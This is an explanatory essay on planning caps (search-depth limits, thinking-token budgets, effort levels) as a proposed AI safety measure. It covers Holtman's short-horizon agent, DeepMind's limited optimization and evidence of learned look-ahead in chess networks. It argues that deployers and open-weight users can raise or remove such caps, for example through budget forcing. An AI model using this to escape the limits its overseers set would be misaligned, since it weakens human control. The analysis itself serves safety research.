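# Removing Planning Caps at Inference Time: Deployers, Open-Weight Users and Horizons Set in Training

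## What a planning cap is and why it has been proposed for safety

A planning cap is a limit on how much, or how far ahead, an AI system may plan while it runs. Systems with planning caps include a chess program that examines at most six moves before it plays, a language model that must answer after a fixed amount of private reasoning, and a coding agent whose operator lets it try a task at most ten times. Engineers usually set such limits to save time and money. Some AI safety researchers think these limits could also make systems safer, because a system that cannot look far ahead has less scope to set up something harmful that people would notice too late.

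A developer can also try to make a system short-sighted through training, by letting it learn only from the near consequences of its actions in the hope that it will then pursue only near consequences. This has a similar aim to a planning cap, but a cap is applied when the system runs rather than when it is trained, which matters once someone other than the developer runs the system.

### Policies, rewards and looking ahead

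Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to act. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard picture, in which an agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action according to a rule called its policy. A reward is a number that scores each step, and a value function estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a given state onward if it follows its policy.

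An agent may follow its policy without deliberating, or it may search, using a model of its surroundings to work out what each possible action would lead to, and what could follow from that, before it acts. The number of future steps it examines is its search depth. Many planners also simulate whole continuations, called rollouts, and the number they simulate is the rollout count.

In a world that does not stop, the usual way to run a search is receding-horizon planning. Control engineers call it model predictive control, and chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s. At every step the planner looks N steps ahead, finds the best sequence of actions over that stretch, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. A planner with N = 10 therefore always looks ten steps ahead and never arrives at the end of its horizon. It chooses the sequence of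 actions for which the expected value of this sum is highest:

r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + … + γᴺ⁻¹·r(N) + γᴺ·V

Here r(1) is the reward at the first step, r(2) the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) shrinks later rewards; when γ = 1, it has no effect. The leaf value V estimates the value of everything after the last step examined. Some planners leave V out, so nothing after step N counts. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats some kind of closing term as part of good design. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the planner adds a learned estimate of long-term value to the first n rewards to keep its plans from being short-sighted.

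Suppose an agent runs a workshop. Working by hand, it earns one unit per step. It could instead spend four steps building a machine, earning nothing during that time, and then earn three units per step. With no discounting and no leaf value, a planner that looks N = 5 steps ahead compares five units by hand with three by machine, and works by hand. It makes the same comparison at every later step, so it never builds the machine. With N = 7 and the same knowledge of machines, the totals are seven and nine, so the agent builds it. A leaf value that credits a finished machine with its later output would make the N = 5 planner build the machine too.

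### The discount factor

A discount factor makes an agent more short-sighted by giving later rewards less weight. It is a number between 0 and 1, written γ, and a reward is multiplied by it once for each step of delay. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0 the agent is completely myopic and pursues only its immediate reward.

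The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the agent behaves roughly as if it counted that many steps in full and none after them. With γ = 0.99, this gives 100 steps. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with models learned from data, defines the effective planning horizon as 1/(1−γ). In Murphy's alternative interpretation, the agent acts as though its interaction with the world had a probability of 1−γ of ending at every step. For a system that takes ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds.

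The figure is only a rough guide, because with γ = 0.99, 37 percent of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to include all but a chosen fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 5 percent, the horizon for γ = 0.99 is 299 steps. The same work treats a hard stop after m steps as another discount function, with weights of zero after step m, so a step limit and a discount factor are formally similar.

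Discounting and a hard planning limit can still produce different behavior in practice. A discounting agent with unlimited search depth will build the workshop's machine whenever γ exceeds about 0.76. That value corresponds to a "horizon" of just over four steps, even though the machine earns nothing before the fifth. For any γ above zero, a large enough reward will outweigh the delay, but a planner with a hard limit of N steps and no leaf value ignores any reward at step N+1, however large.

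Engineers have good reasons to keep a horizon short. Long searches take more computation, and errors in the planner's model of the world do more harm over a long horizon. *POMRL* finds that the best planning horizon grows with the amount of data used to build the model, so a planner with a poor model can do better by planning less far ahead.

A developer may use a discount factor during training, where it helps determine which behaviour the system learns. A planner that runs after training may also use one, as a setting like N.

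### Language models, weights and who runs them

Developers don't write an N-step planner into an ordinary language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning systems as producing a chain of thought before they reply, in which the model breaks the problem into smaller steps and compares possible answers. This takes extra computing power at inference, when people use the trained model. A thinking budget limits the number of tokens used for this reasoning, not the number of steps into the future that the model can consider. Developers also surround models with scaffolding, software that gives them tools and memory and lets them plan and pursue goals. One simple form is an outer loop, a program that calls the model repeatedly and carries results from one call to the next.

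A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its network affect one another. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly. Afterwards, they change only if someone trains the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Giving a model more time to think does not change its weights.

The two main forms of access to a model are hosted and open-weight. The developer or another company keeps a hosted model's weights on its own machines, and customers send requests through an interface. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a somewhat stricter definition that requires the complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a description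 of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Under that definition, users have the code that runs the model as well as the model itself.

Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explain how releasing a model's weights changes who controls it. A company that hosts a model can enforce the same parameters for everybody and monitor use. Once it releases the weights, oversight passes to the people who download them, and the company cannot undo the release. The largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, so mainly well-resourced users can change models at the frontier. Deployers sit between developers and end users. They are the people and companies that run a model for others, on their own machines or through a developer's service.

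### Holtman's short time horizon agent

The clearest proposal to use a planning cap for safety comes from Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). The paper considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he uses the term to mean hypothetical systems that match or exceed humans at general problem solving. He assumes that any goal people write down for such a system will be somewhat inaccurate, so a powerful agent may achieve the stated goal perfectly while doing great harm.

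His designs separate two worlds. In the learning world, the agent acts, observes what happens and keeps a record, which a machine learning system uses to produce a function that predicts how the world will respond. The planning world is a projection that the agent's computing core builds anew at every step from the current state, the learned prediction function and a reward function. The agent computes the best policy for the planning world, then takes that policy's recommended action in the learning world.

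Holtman deliberately makes the planning world inaccurate, hence the term "counterfactual", whereas an ordinary agent would make it as accurate as its learning allows. The short time horizon agent's planning world extends only N steps, but the agent keeps acting indefinitely. It is in effect a receding-horizon planner without a leaf value.

Holtman claims that a planning cap has three safety benefits. First, the agent will never start a plan to invest in new capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps, so overseers can more easily interpret its actions and foresee bad outcomes. Second, it is easier to write a safe enough reward function, because a mistaken view about events that can only happen in the far future has no immediate consequences for safety. Third, in an all-out fight between the agent and human opponents, the humans could exploit its short-sightedness.

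All of these follow from how Holtman defines the agent, and their practical worth depends on how long a step lasts. A cap of thirty steps leaves room for very little scheming if each step lasts a tenth of a second, but it leaves a month if each step lasts a day.

The definition also puts N in the planning world. This is the only difference between the short-sighted agent and Holtman's ordinary agent, which plans without any limit. The two have the same learning world and can share the same learning system, so somebody able to edit the planning part of the program could turn the short-sighted agent into a far-sighted one without retraining anything. In discussing the emergency stops he proposes in the same paper, Holtman argues that an AGI should have several redundant safety mechanisms and layers of oversight, so that they are unlikely to fail together.

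He had used a finite look-ahead six months earlier for a more mundane purpose. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, needed an agent that could compute its next action with a finite amount of time and memory, and so let it look only n steps ahead. The calculation builds up from the end:

V₀ = 0, and Vₙ₊₁(s) = the highest expected value, over all possible actions, of r + γ·Vₙ(s′)

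where s is the present state and s′ the next one. Setting V₀ to zero means that whatever follows the last step is worth nothing. A discount factor works alongside the step limit here, and the agent feels the effect of both.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a more general reason to want short-sighted systems. Such systems seem more likely to give up a given kind of power once they are done with it, whereas agents with long-term aims seem more likely to want to keep it. The paper also gives two reasons to expect far-sighted agents anyway: people will want AI systems to take on long-term tasks such as running factories, and training on tasks with many sequential steps will produce far-sighted agents by default.

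### Google DeepMind on limited optimization

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, discusses these ideas under the name "limited optimization". The aim is to address specification gaming, in which a system's rewards encourage bad behaviour that its trainers did not intend. Better oversight can catch some of this behaviour. Limited optimization is meant to help even when the trainers miss it, by restricting the amount or kind of optimization the system does at inference.

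One family of designs makes the agent pursue its target less strongly. A satisficer takes the first action that scores above some threshold. A quantilizer picks at random from the best few percent of actions. The rationale for both is that finding a way to exploit a flaw in the reward takes more optimization than finding the intended behaviour. Shah and colleagues do not expect the benefit to justify the significant loss of performance that comes from restricting the agent's planning and execution uniformly.

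That is an expectation, not a measurement. Neither a satisficer nor a quantilizer is a planning cap in Holtman's sense, which limits how many steps ahead an agent looks but not how hard it optimizes within those steps. The complaint about uniform restriction fits a tight thinking budget better, because that restricts harmless and harmful reasoning alike.

Shah and colleagues apply the limit on planning horizon during training. In myopic training, outcomes beyond a set time cannot influence how the system is updated, so it has no incentive to develop elaborate plans for exploiting its reward. Its short-term performance need not suffer, but they acknowledge that a naive version might produce agents that cannot plan for the long term at all. To address this, they propose having a trusted overseer also reward plans that look sensible, as in *MONA* (2025). They note that the approaches they group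 under limited optimization have generally not been tested in frontier systems, with this one a notable exception.

For performance reasons, the DeepMind authors are more hopeful about a short horizon in training than about a general limit on optimization at inference. They do not discuss what happens when the person running the system would rather remove the limit.

### The argument against relying on caps

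That question leads to a different objection to planning caps, which has four premises:

1. A planning cap is a setting outside the model's weights.
2. Deployers, and people who run open-weight models, control that setting.
3. Raising the cap pays, because the system then gets better results.
4. A horizon set in training survives the same changes.

Therefore the cap is the weaker safeguard.

A "weaker" safeguard here is one that doesn't last as long. The argument would hold even if a cap, while in force, restricted a system more tightly than any training method. Under premises 1 and 2, people other than the developer can raise the cap, and under premise 3, they have a motive to do so. Without premise 3, a cap could last for years simply because nobody had a reason to raise it.

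The comparison depends on Premise 4, which needs two distinctions. The first is between the training horizon, which is the span of future outcomes that can affect how training updates a model, and the goal horizon, which is the span of future outcomes that the finished system actually acts to bring about. A developer sets the training horizon directly but can only hope that the goal horizon will match it. The second distinction concerns "the same changes". Read narrowly, the phrase covers only what a person can do by turning up settings, such as making the model search deeper, think longer or make more attempts. But a trained horizon is stored in the weights, and someone who has downloaded them can also change them by fine-tuning.

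## What a cap on search or thinking does and does not limit

A cap on an AI system's planning may limit its search depth, rollout count, thinking tokens or number of actions, and capping one of these often leaves the others unlimited. An engineer can set any of these limits as a number. The goal horizon, which Holtman wanted to shorten, is different because people have to infer it from the system's behaviour.

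The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* has separate numbers for most of these. It helps steer a simulated robot past moving obstacles to a goal, searching five steps ahead and considering ten actions at each point. Each search gets 100 node expansions, where an expansion adds the states reachable from one examined state to the search tree. The robot can take up to 500 steps in an episode, a hundred times the planner's depth.

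Limits on depth and on expansions are not fully independent. In the shielding team's measurements, the number of expansions their planner needed rose roughly exponentially as the depth increased from two to nine. A tight cap on expansions therefore tends to keep a tree search shallow. A depth cap does much less to limit expansions, since a planner limited to five steps can still use an enormous number of them to explore different five-step futures. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the MuZero paper, reports the depth of its search trees separately from the number of simulations. It also reports results for a single trained network run with several simulation counts, including zero, so the network's weights did not fix the count.

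The number of actions an agent may take and how far ahead it plans can be limited independently. Holtman's short-sighted agent acts indefinitely but never looks more than N steps ahead. An agent that may act only once can still choose that action for its long-term effects, such as planting a tree or signing a thirty-year lease.

### Working or investing

The workshop from the previous section, with a slightly slower machine, shows how depth, leaf values and discounting interact. Working by hand yields 1 per step. Investing means building the machine, which yields 0 for five steps and then 3 per step forever.

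For a planner with no discounting and no leaf value, searching to depth N, working brings in N units and investing brings in 3 × (N − 5), provided N is at least 5. At depth 7, working brings in 7 and investing 6, so the planner works at this step and every later one. At depth 8, the totals are 8 and 9, so it starts investing at once. Plans that mix the two, such as working for a step and then investing, never beat the better of the pure plans. Raising the depth from 7 to 8 therefore reverses the agent's choice without changing anything it has learned.

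Now add a leaf value that the agent learned with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, and suppose that it is accurate for an agent that chooses well. With no machine started, the best course is to invest, and its value is

3 × 0.95⁵ / (1 − 0.95) = 46.43

Working for ever would be worth only 20. One step into the building, the wait is shorter and the value is 3 × 0.95⁴ / 0.05 = 48.87. A planner of depth 1 adds the reward of its single step to the discounted leaf value of the state it reaches:

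work: 1 + 0.95 × 46.43 = 45.1

invest: 0 + 0.95 × 48.87 = 46.4

So the planner invests, even though it searches only one step ahead and the machine returns nothing until the sixth. A one-step cap is the tightest depth cap that still allows any search, yet it doesn't change the choice, because the leaf value already accounts for returns beyond that step.

That depends on the experience from which the agent learned the leaf value. If it learned from a worker who never finishes a machine, having one-fifth of a machine and having none would both have a value of 20. The depth-1 planner would then compare 1 + 19 with 0 + 19 and keep working.

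With a lower discount factor, raising the depth cap does not make the agent invest, even if the cap is removed entirely. If γ = 0.8 in both the planner's sum and any leaf value, working for ever is worth 1 / 0.2 = 5.00 and investing is worth 3 × 0.8⁵ / 0.2 = 4.92. Working also comes out ahead at every finite depth, because cutting the sum short removes more from the value of investing than from the value of working. At depth 8, where the undiscounted planner invested, the totals are now 4.16 for working and 2.40 for investing. The margin without a cap is thin, though, and investing is worth more once 3γ⁵ exceeds 1, which happens when γ passes about 0.803.

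The planner's discount factor can differ from the one used in training. Suppose someone sets the planner's γ to 1 but keeps a leaf value learned at γ = 0.8. At depth 1, working now scores 1 + 5.00 = 6.00 and investing scores 0 + 6.14, so the agent builds the machine even though its learned value is as short-sighted as before.

A depth cap limits the goal horizon only if the leaf value does not count outcomes beyond the cap. Holtman's agent meets this condition because it has no leaf value, but many practical planners use leaf values that do count later outcomes.

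### Short searches with a learned long-term value

The shielding planner is one of these. Its leaf value is a Q-function, a learned estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. In one of the paper's illustrations, the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the two routes look equally good within the planning horizon. A puddle that would lower the reward lies on the right, near the goal and beyond the horizon. The planner goes left because the Q-function's estimate includes the puddle's effect on the reward.

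The team also proved how much a short search can cost. If the learned value is never wrong by more than ε, and the planner searches its n steps thoroughly, then the loss compared with perfect play is at most

2 × ε × γⁿ

Searching deeper lowers the bound on the loss by shrinking γⁿ. If the leaf values are perfect, ε is zero and there is no loss at any depth. Deeper search compensates for errors in the leaf values, so the more accurate those values are, the less a depth cap reduces performance.

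In the hardest test environment, where the robot must get through openings in two thick rotating walls, an agent with a planning horizon of 1 did much worse than one with a horizon of 5, both in reward and in how often the safety system had to step in. An agent with a horizon of 9 learned faster than the one with 5, but the two ended at the same performance. So the extra four steps brought no lasting gain once the estimate of long-term value was good. The poor result at horizon 1 shows that a very tight cap can still hurt a system whose value estimate is imperfect, as any learned estimate will be.

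The comparison covered one environment, and the planner took over only when the robot's learned policy proposed an action from which the robot could not safely recover. The agents also used their planners during training, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if someone raised an agent's planning depth after training.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports broader evidence from experiments that removed or changed parts of MuZero. In most of the environments tested, simple, shallow planning often did as well as deeper or more complex planning. In difficult environments, search was ineffective without a strong value function or policy to guide it, even with a perfect simulator. The researchers suspect that many popular test environments don't demand sophisticated reasoning, so shallow search may do worse on harder problems. Still, much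 of these systems' far-sightedness was in what the networks had learned, which a cap on search depth does not limit.

### A chess network that does not search

A system with no search to limit is the hard case for a depth cap. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, normally combines a neural network with tree search, but the network can also play alone. It passes a position once through 15 layers and gives every legal move a probability. Without search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network reaches this level by using rules of thumb or by working out future moves internally.

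The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning line. They kept only the puzzles that the full Leela network solved and a smaller, weaker version did not, which left about 22,500 positions where simple heuristics probably do not suffice. They count each player's turn as one move, so the first move is the one about to be played, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next turn.

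The network holds a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. They altered the board slightly, ran the network on the altered board, and copied the activations for one square at one layer into a run on the original board. Then they measured how much this lowered the network's log odds for the correct first move. Overwriting the layer 10 activations for the square where the third move would land lowered them by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands. These effects averaged only 0.55.

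A component in the twelfth layer appears to carry information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. When Jenner and colleagues set that connection, one of about 1.5 million similar entries in the network, to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads only the network's activations, to predict the move two turns ahead. It identified the landing square with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights, so most of the accuracy came from what the original network had learned.

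These were unusually difficult positions, selected because they seemed to call for look-ahead, and the team followed only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network. Using probes, he found information about moves up to the seventh in the sequence, which is the player's third turn after the current one. The probes were less accurate for later moves, and their accuracy for the seventh was low but still better than for a random network. Cruz also collected 609 positions with two roughly equal lines of play. Interfering with the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it considers more than one continuation.

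Cruz cannot say whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction matters little to someone relying on a depth cap, because the external search depth was already zero in these experiments and whatever produces the look-ahead is in the weights.

Look-ahead inside a network does not always determine what the network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", where the network would have chosen the winning move if stopped at an intermediate layer but did not choose it in its final output. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent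 on solved puzzles.

A learned preference for safe play seems to override the look-ahead. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3 percent involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by shifting the activations at a late layer so that the network gave less weight to avoiding the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved.

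Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar case by a different method. In one position, White could checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 percent and another move 35.8 percent. They traced the low probability to excessive weight on defensive considerations around a single pawn.

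Given these findings, evidence of look-ahead inside a network does not establish that its choices follow from that look-ahead, and short-sighted choices do not show that the network lacks the relevant computation. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's own value estimate was better for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. With enough external search, the full engine also found the forgotten solutions. A depth cap can therefore keep a system from acting on some of what it has computed without preventing the computation itself.

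Google DeepMind researchers deliberately built a far-sighted chess player that does not search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, their program gets the network's estimate for every legal move and picks the move with the highest. It is in effect a planner of depth 1 with a very good leaf value, and Stockfish did the searching while the researchers were preparing the training data.

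The program reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans tend to resign lost positions where programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. On 10,000 puzzles that required the whole winning sequence, the program solved 95.4 percent. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system, solved 95.6 percent with 400 simulations per move. Search still helps strong programs. In the team's own tournament, Leela's rating rose from 2418 when it looked one move ahead to 2858 with 400 simulations.

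One of the program's weaknesses comes directly from its leaf value. The training data gave every position with a forced checkmate a winning chance of 100 percent, whether the mate was three moves away or thirty. When several winning moves tied, the program sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to finish the game. The researchers had to use Stockfish to choose among the moves in such positions. A discounted value would have ranked the quicker mate higher. The program's goal horizon is still long, because from the opening onward it picks moves for their effect on the result of the game, which may be dozens of moves away.

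Chess is a favourable setting for this because the rules are fixed, a win is well defined, and strong engines provide plenty of training data. Jenner and colleagues warn that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. The chess networks do establish that a search depth of zero is compatible with a long goal horizon.

### Long thinking about a short question

A thinking budget limits the planning horizon less directly than a cap on search depth does, because tokens don't correspond to steps into the future. A language model may need tens of thousands of tokens to find an arithmetic error in a long set of accounts, a task that involves nothing beyond the answer. The plan "Buy the land now and sell it when the railway arrives" may span decades but takes only about a dozen words. A tight budget would prevent the model from finding the error but allow it to make the plan.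 Budgets do restrict long-term plans that take a lot of reasoning to work out, such as those with many interdependent steps.

A larger token budget does not necessarily make a model look ahead either. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions that require following a chain of links through a database of facts. It compared step-by-step reasoning, in which the model picks whichever next link looks best, with methods that simulate where a link would lead. A larger budget made almost no difference to the step-by-step method, but the paper's own planner, FLARE, kept improving as the budget grew. By default, FLARE simulates paths three steps deep and uses the results to revise its estimate of the first step.

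Wang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning is not planning depends on their definition of reasoning as choosing the step with the best immediate score. Models trained to reason can do more, since they may write out several options and their consequences before choosing one. The team's results on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent completes tasks through a series of commands, also suggest this. FLARE succeeded in 77.8 percent of tasks, while a model trained with reinforcement learning that thinks before acting succeeded in 77.4 percent, and the team credits that model with partial look-ahead. A thinking budget may well reduce real planning in such a model, but it does not set a maximum number of steps ahead that the model can plan.

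### Many shallow rollouts

An operator might cap the depth of each rollout but not the number of rollouts. In the workshop, with no leaf value and no discounting, the best plan after a million different seven-step rollouts is still to work by hand, which gives 7. More rollouts help the planner find the best seven-step plan, but none of them includes the eighth step, at which investing would overtake working by hand.

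Wang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising partial plans and drops the rest. Their version ranks partial plans by the total immediate score of their steps so far. However many plans it keeps, it will discard the best one after the first decision in some environment. If the search keeps B plans, this happens when B bad first steps all have higher immediate scores than the good one, because the search drops the good step before reaching the reward it leads to. Wang and colleagues also show that in some environments, simulating a single step ahead finds the best plan, while every method based only on immediate scores earns nothing.

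For their experiments they built traps, first steps that score well at once but lead to poor results later. These are the averages across their question-answering datasets:

| Method | Falls into the trap at the first step | Recovers after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Look-ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Beam search fell into the traps more often than the method that considered one option at a time. But on ordinary questions from the same datasets, it consistently beat step-by-step reasoning, and on one dataset, with one of the two agent frameworks tested, it slightly beat look-ahead for all four language models. Wider search can make up for some poor judgement about the next step, even though it does not consider later steps.

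The proof also assumes that a step's immediate score may contain no information about long-term value. If an accurate estimate of long-term value replaced that score, a method that kept only one plan would avoid the traps, for the same reason that the depth-1 planner in the workshop invests. So whether many shallow rollouts stay short-sighted depends on how the system evaluates the point where each one stops.

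That judgement is hard to keep short-sighted when a language model makes it. In FLARE, a language model compares and scores the simulated paths, and it can score a path higher because of where the path seems to be heading after the third step. A coding agent that makes ten complete attempts at a task and keeps the one that passes the tests is selecting on even later consequences. Each attempt runs to the end of the task, so a cap on the number of attempts does not reduce how far ahead those consequences lie.

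## Where the setting sits and who can change it

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument against planning caps are that a cap is outside the model's weights and that deployers and open-weight users control it. Whether these are true of a particular cap depends on which part of the system enforces it. The cap may be a number in a search program, code that stops a language model's thinking after a set number of tokens, an instruction the model learned to follow during training, or a limit enforced by the hosting company's servers.

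### A number in a search program

A search program enforces a depth cap with a counter. Before it looks beyond a state, it checks how many steps that state is from the current one. If the count has reached the limit, the program does not search past that state and uses the leaf value, if it has one. For a rollout cap, it only has to count finished simulations.

The limit is a number that the program reads from a settings file or from the command that starts the search. Most chess engines accept a maximum depth in that command, so whoever sends it decides how deep the engine searches. Someone with the source code can change the limit even if the program offers no setting for it. Neither change affects the network that supplies the leaf values.

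Premise 1 is therefore true of search caps. Whether Premise 2 is true depends on whose computer runs the search. If a company runs it on its own servers and sends customers only the chosen move, the customers cannot access the cap.

### Code that counts thinking tokens

At each step, a language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software, called the decoding code, uses the scores to choose one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reasoning model puts special markers at the start and end of its thinking, so the decoding code can tell when the model is thinking and can intervene.

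vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running models on one's own machines. As vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* describes, a request can include a thinking budget, and the program starts counting tokens at the opening marker. When the count reaches the budget, vLLM changes the scores so that the closing marker has to come next. The model then continues from a text in which the thinking is already over, and so it answers. To make the break less abrupt, the operator can have vLLM insert a sentence just before the marker, announcing that it is time to give the solution.

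Other limiters differ mainly in how abruptly they end the model's thinking. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* describes one that lets the model run over by up to 10 percent to finish its sentence, so a budget of 1,000 tokens may allow 1,100. The limiter in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) starts raising the scores of a line break and the closing marker at about 95 percent of the budget. The model then often stops by itself, and if it doesn't, the code forces both tokens at the limit.

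The same kind of code can also make a model think for longer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, which can either shorten or extend a model's thinking. To shorten it, the code adds the closing marker early, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". To extend it, the code blocks the marker when the model is about to end its thinking and adds "Wait" instead. The model then has to continue a text that seems to express doubt. In the paper's example, the model counts the r's in "raspberry", gets two and is about to stop. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

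*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) combines the two directions to get an exact length. Its code keeps adding "Wait" until the count reaches the target, and only then allows the closing marker. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the gains from blocking the marker levelled off by the sixth time, and that blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

Budget forcing also weakens a possible reply to premise 1, that a developer could avoid the need for an external cap by training a model to think only briefly. Whoever controls the decoding code can block such a model's closing marker too, and keep it thinking without changing its weights. The extra thinking may not be useful, since a model that was not trained to reason at length may just repeat itself.

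#### Limits that nobody has switched on

Thinking-token limiters usually have no effect unless someone sets a budget. When a request to vLLM contains no thinking budget, only the ordinary limits on the length of the whole response apply. PaddlePaddle's *Thinking Budget Logits Processor* describes a similar tool for FastDeploy, another open-source serving program. That tool also applies no cap if the request omits the budget, or if it cannot identify the markers that open and close the thinking. In *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*, a post on vLLM's forum, a user reported trying to stop a model from using up its whole output on thinking, but passing the budget in a form that the software ignored without warning.

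Customers may be able to override a deployer's default. An operator can start a vLLM server with thinking turned off by default, but a request that turns it on takes priority. To enforce a limit on customers, the operator has to check or rewrite their requests before they reach vLLM, for example by replacing any thinking budget above 2,000 with 2,000.

Even a limiter that works as intended counts only the tokens between the two markers. NVIDIA's switches off once it has closed the thinking, and does not prevent the model from continuing to reason in the visible answer. Google Cloud's *Thinking* warns of a similar problem with two of Google's older models, where text that looks like reasoning may still appear in the output when customers set the thinking budget to zero. A user could also prompt such reasoning by asking for a step-by-step answer. A limit on the whole response would cover that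 reasoning, but could cut off the answer.

### Instructions the model learned to follow

A developer can instead train the model to control the length of its own thinking. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, give a full recipe. They started from a small open reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and a set of 40,000 mathematics problems. To each problem they added the instruction "Think for n tokens", with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning with this reward:

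reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |n − tokens used|

If the instruction specifies 1,000 tokens and the model uses 2,000, the penalty is 0.3, so a correct answer earns 0.7. A correct answer scores worse than a wrong answer of exactly the right length only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens. The reward therefore trains the model to match the requested length, but nearly always gives more weight to correctness.

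After 700 training steps, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model for another 120 with a different reward, which treats n as a maximum:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the response gets longer)

This number is 0.5 when the response is exactly at the limit, so a correct answer that runs slightly over still earns more than a wrong one. The penalty is gradual because the training method would not work with a hard cutoff.

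On mathematics, the first version of the model produced average lengths within about 3 percent of the instructed target, but on other kinds of question it was off by 20 to 40 percent. The errors were largest when the model was instructed to think at length about questions that needed little thought. An operator who relies on such an instruction as a cap would therefore limit thinking only loosely, especially on tasks unlike those used in training.

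At least one company, South Korea's NAVER, has used this method in its own model, HyperCLOVA X THINK. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how NAVER trained the model on the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens", with five values of N from 1,024 to 16,384.

Premise 1 needs a qualification because the cap has two parts. Anyone who writes the prompt can change the number in the instruction, which is outside the weights, but the tendency to obey that number is in the weights and takes further training to change. A person who wants more thinking doesn't need to remove the tendency, because they can ask for more in the prompt.

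#### Anthropic's effort levels

Anthropic's Claude models have a setting of this type. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. A customer can choose a level in a request. Otherwise, the model uses its default, which is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and high for the other models.

Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the effort level reaches the model as part of the request, alongside the prompt. Anthropic trained the model to behave differently at each level, and that behaviour is in the weights. Effort affects the model's actions as well as its thinking. At a higher level, a coding agent reads more files, runs more tests and goes further through a task before it checks in with the user. At a lower level, it is more likely to ask for information than to use tokens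 finding it.

Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort the model may skip thinking on an easy question, but it still thinks about one that is hard enough. The hard limit is a separate setting, max_tokens, which covers both the thinking and the text in a single response. The server cuts the response off when it reaches that limit.

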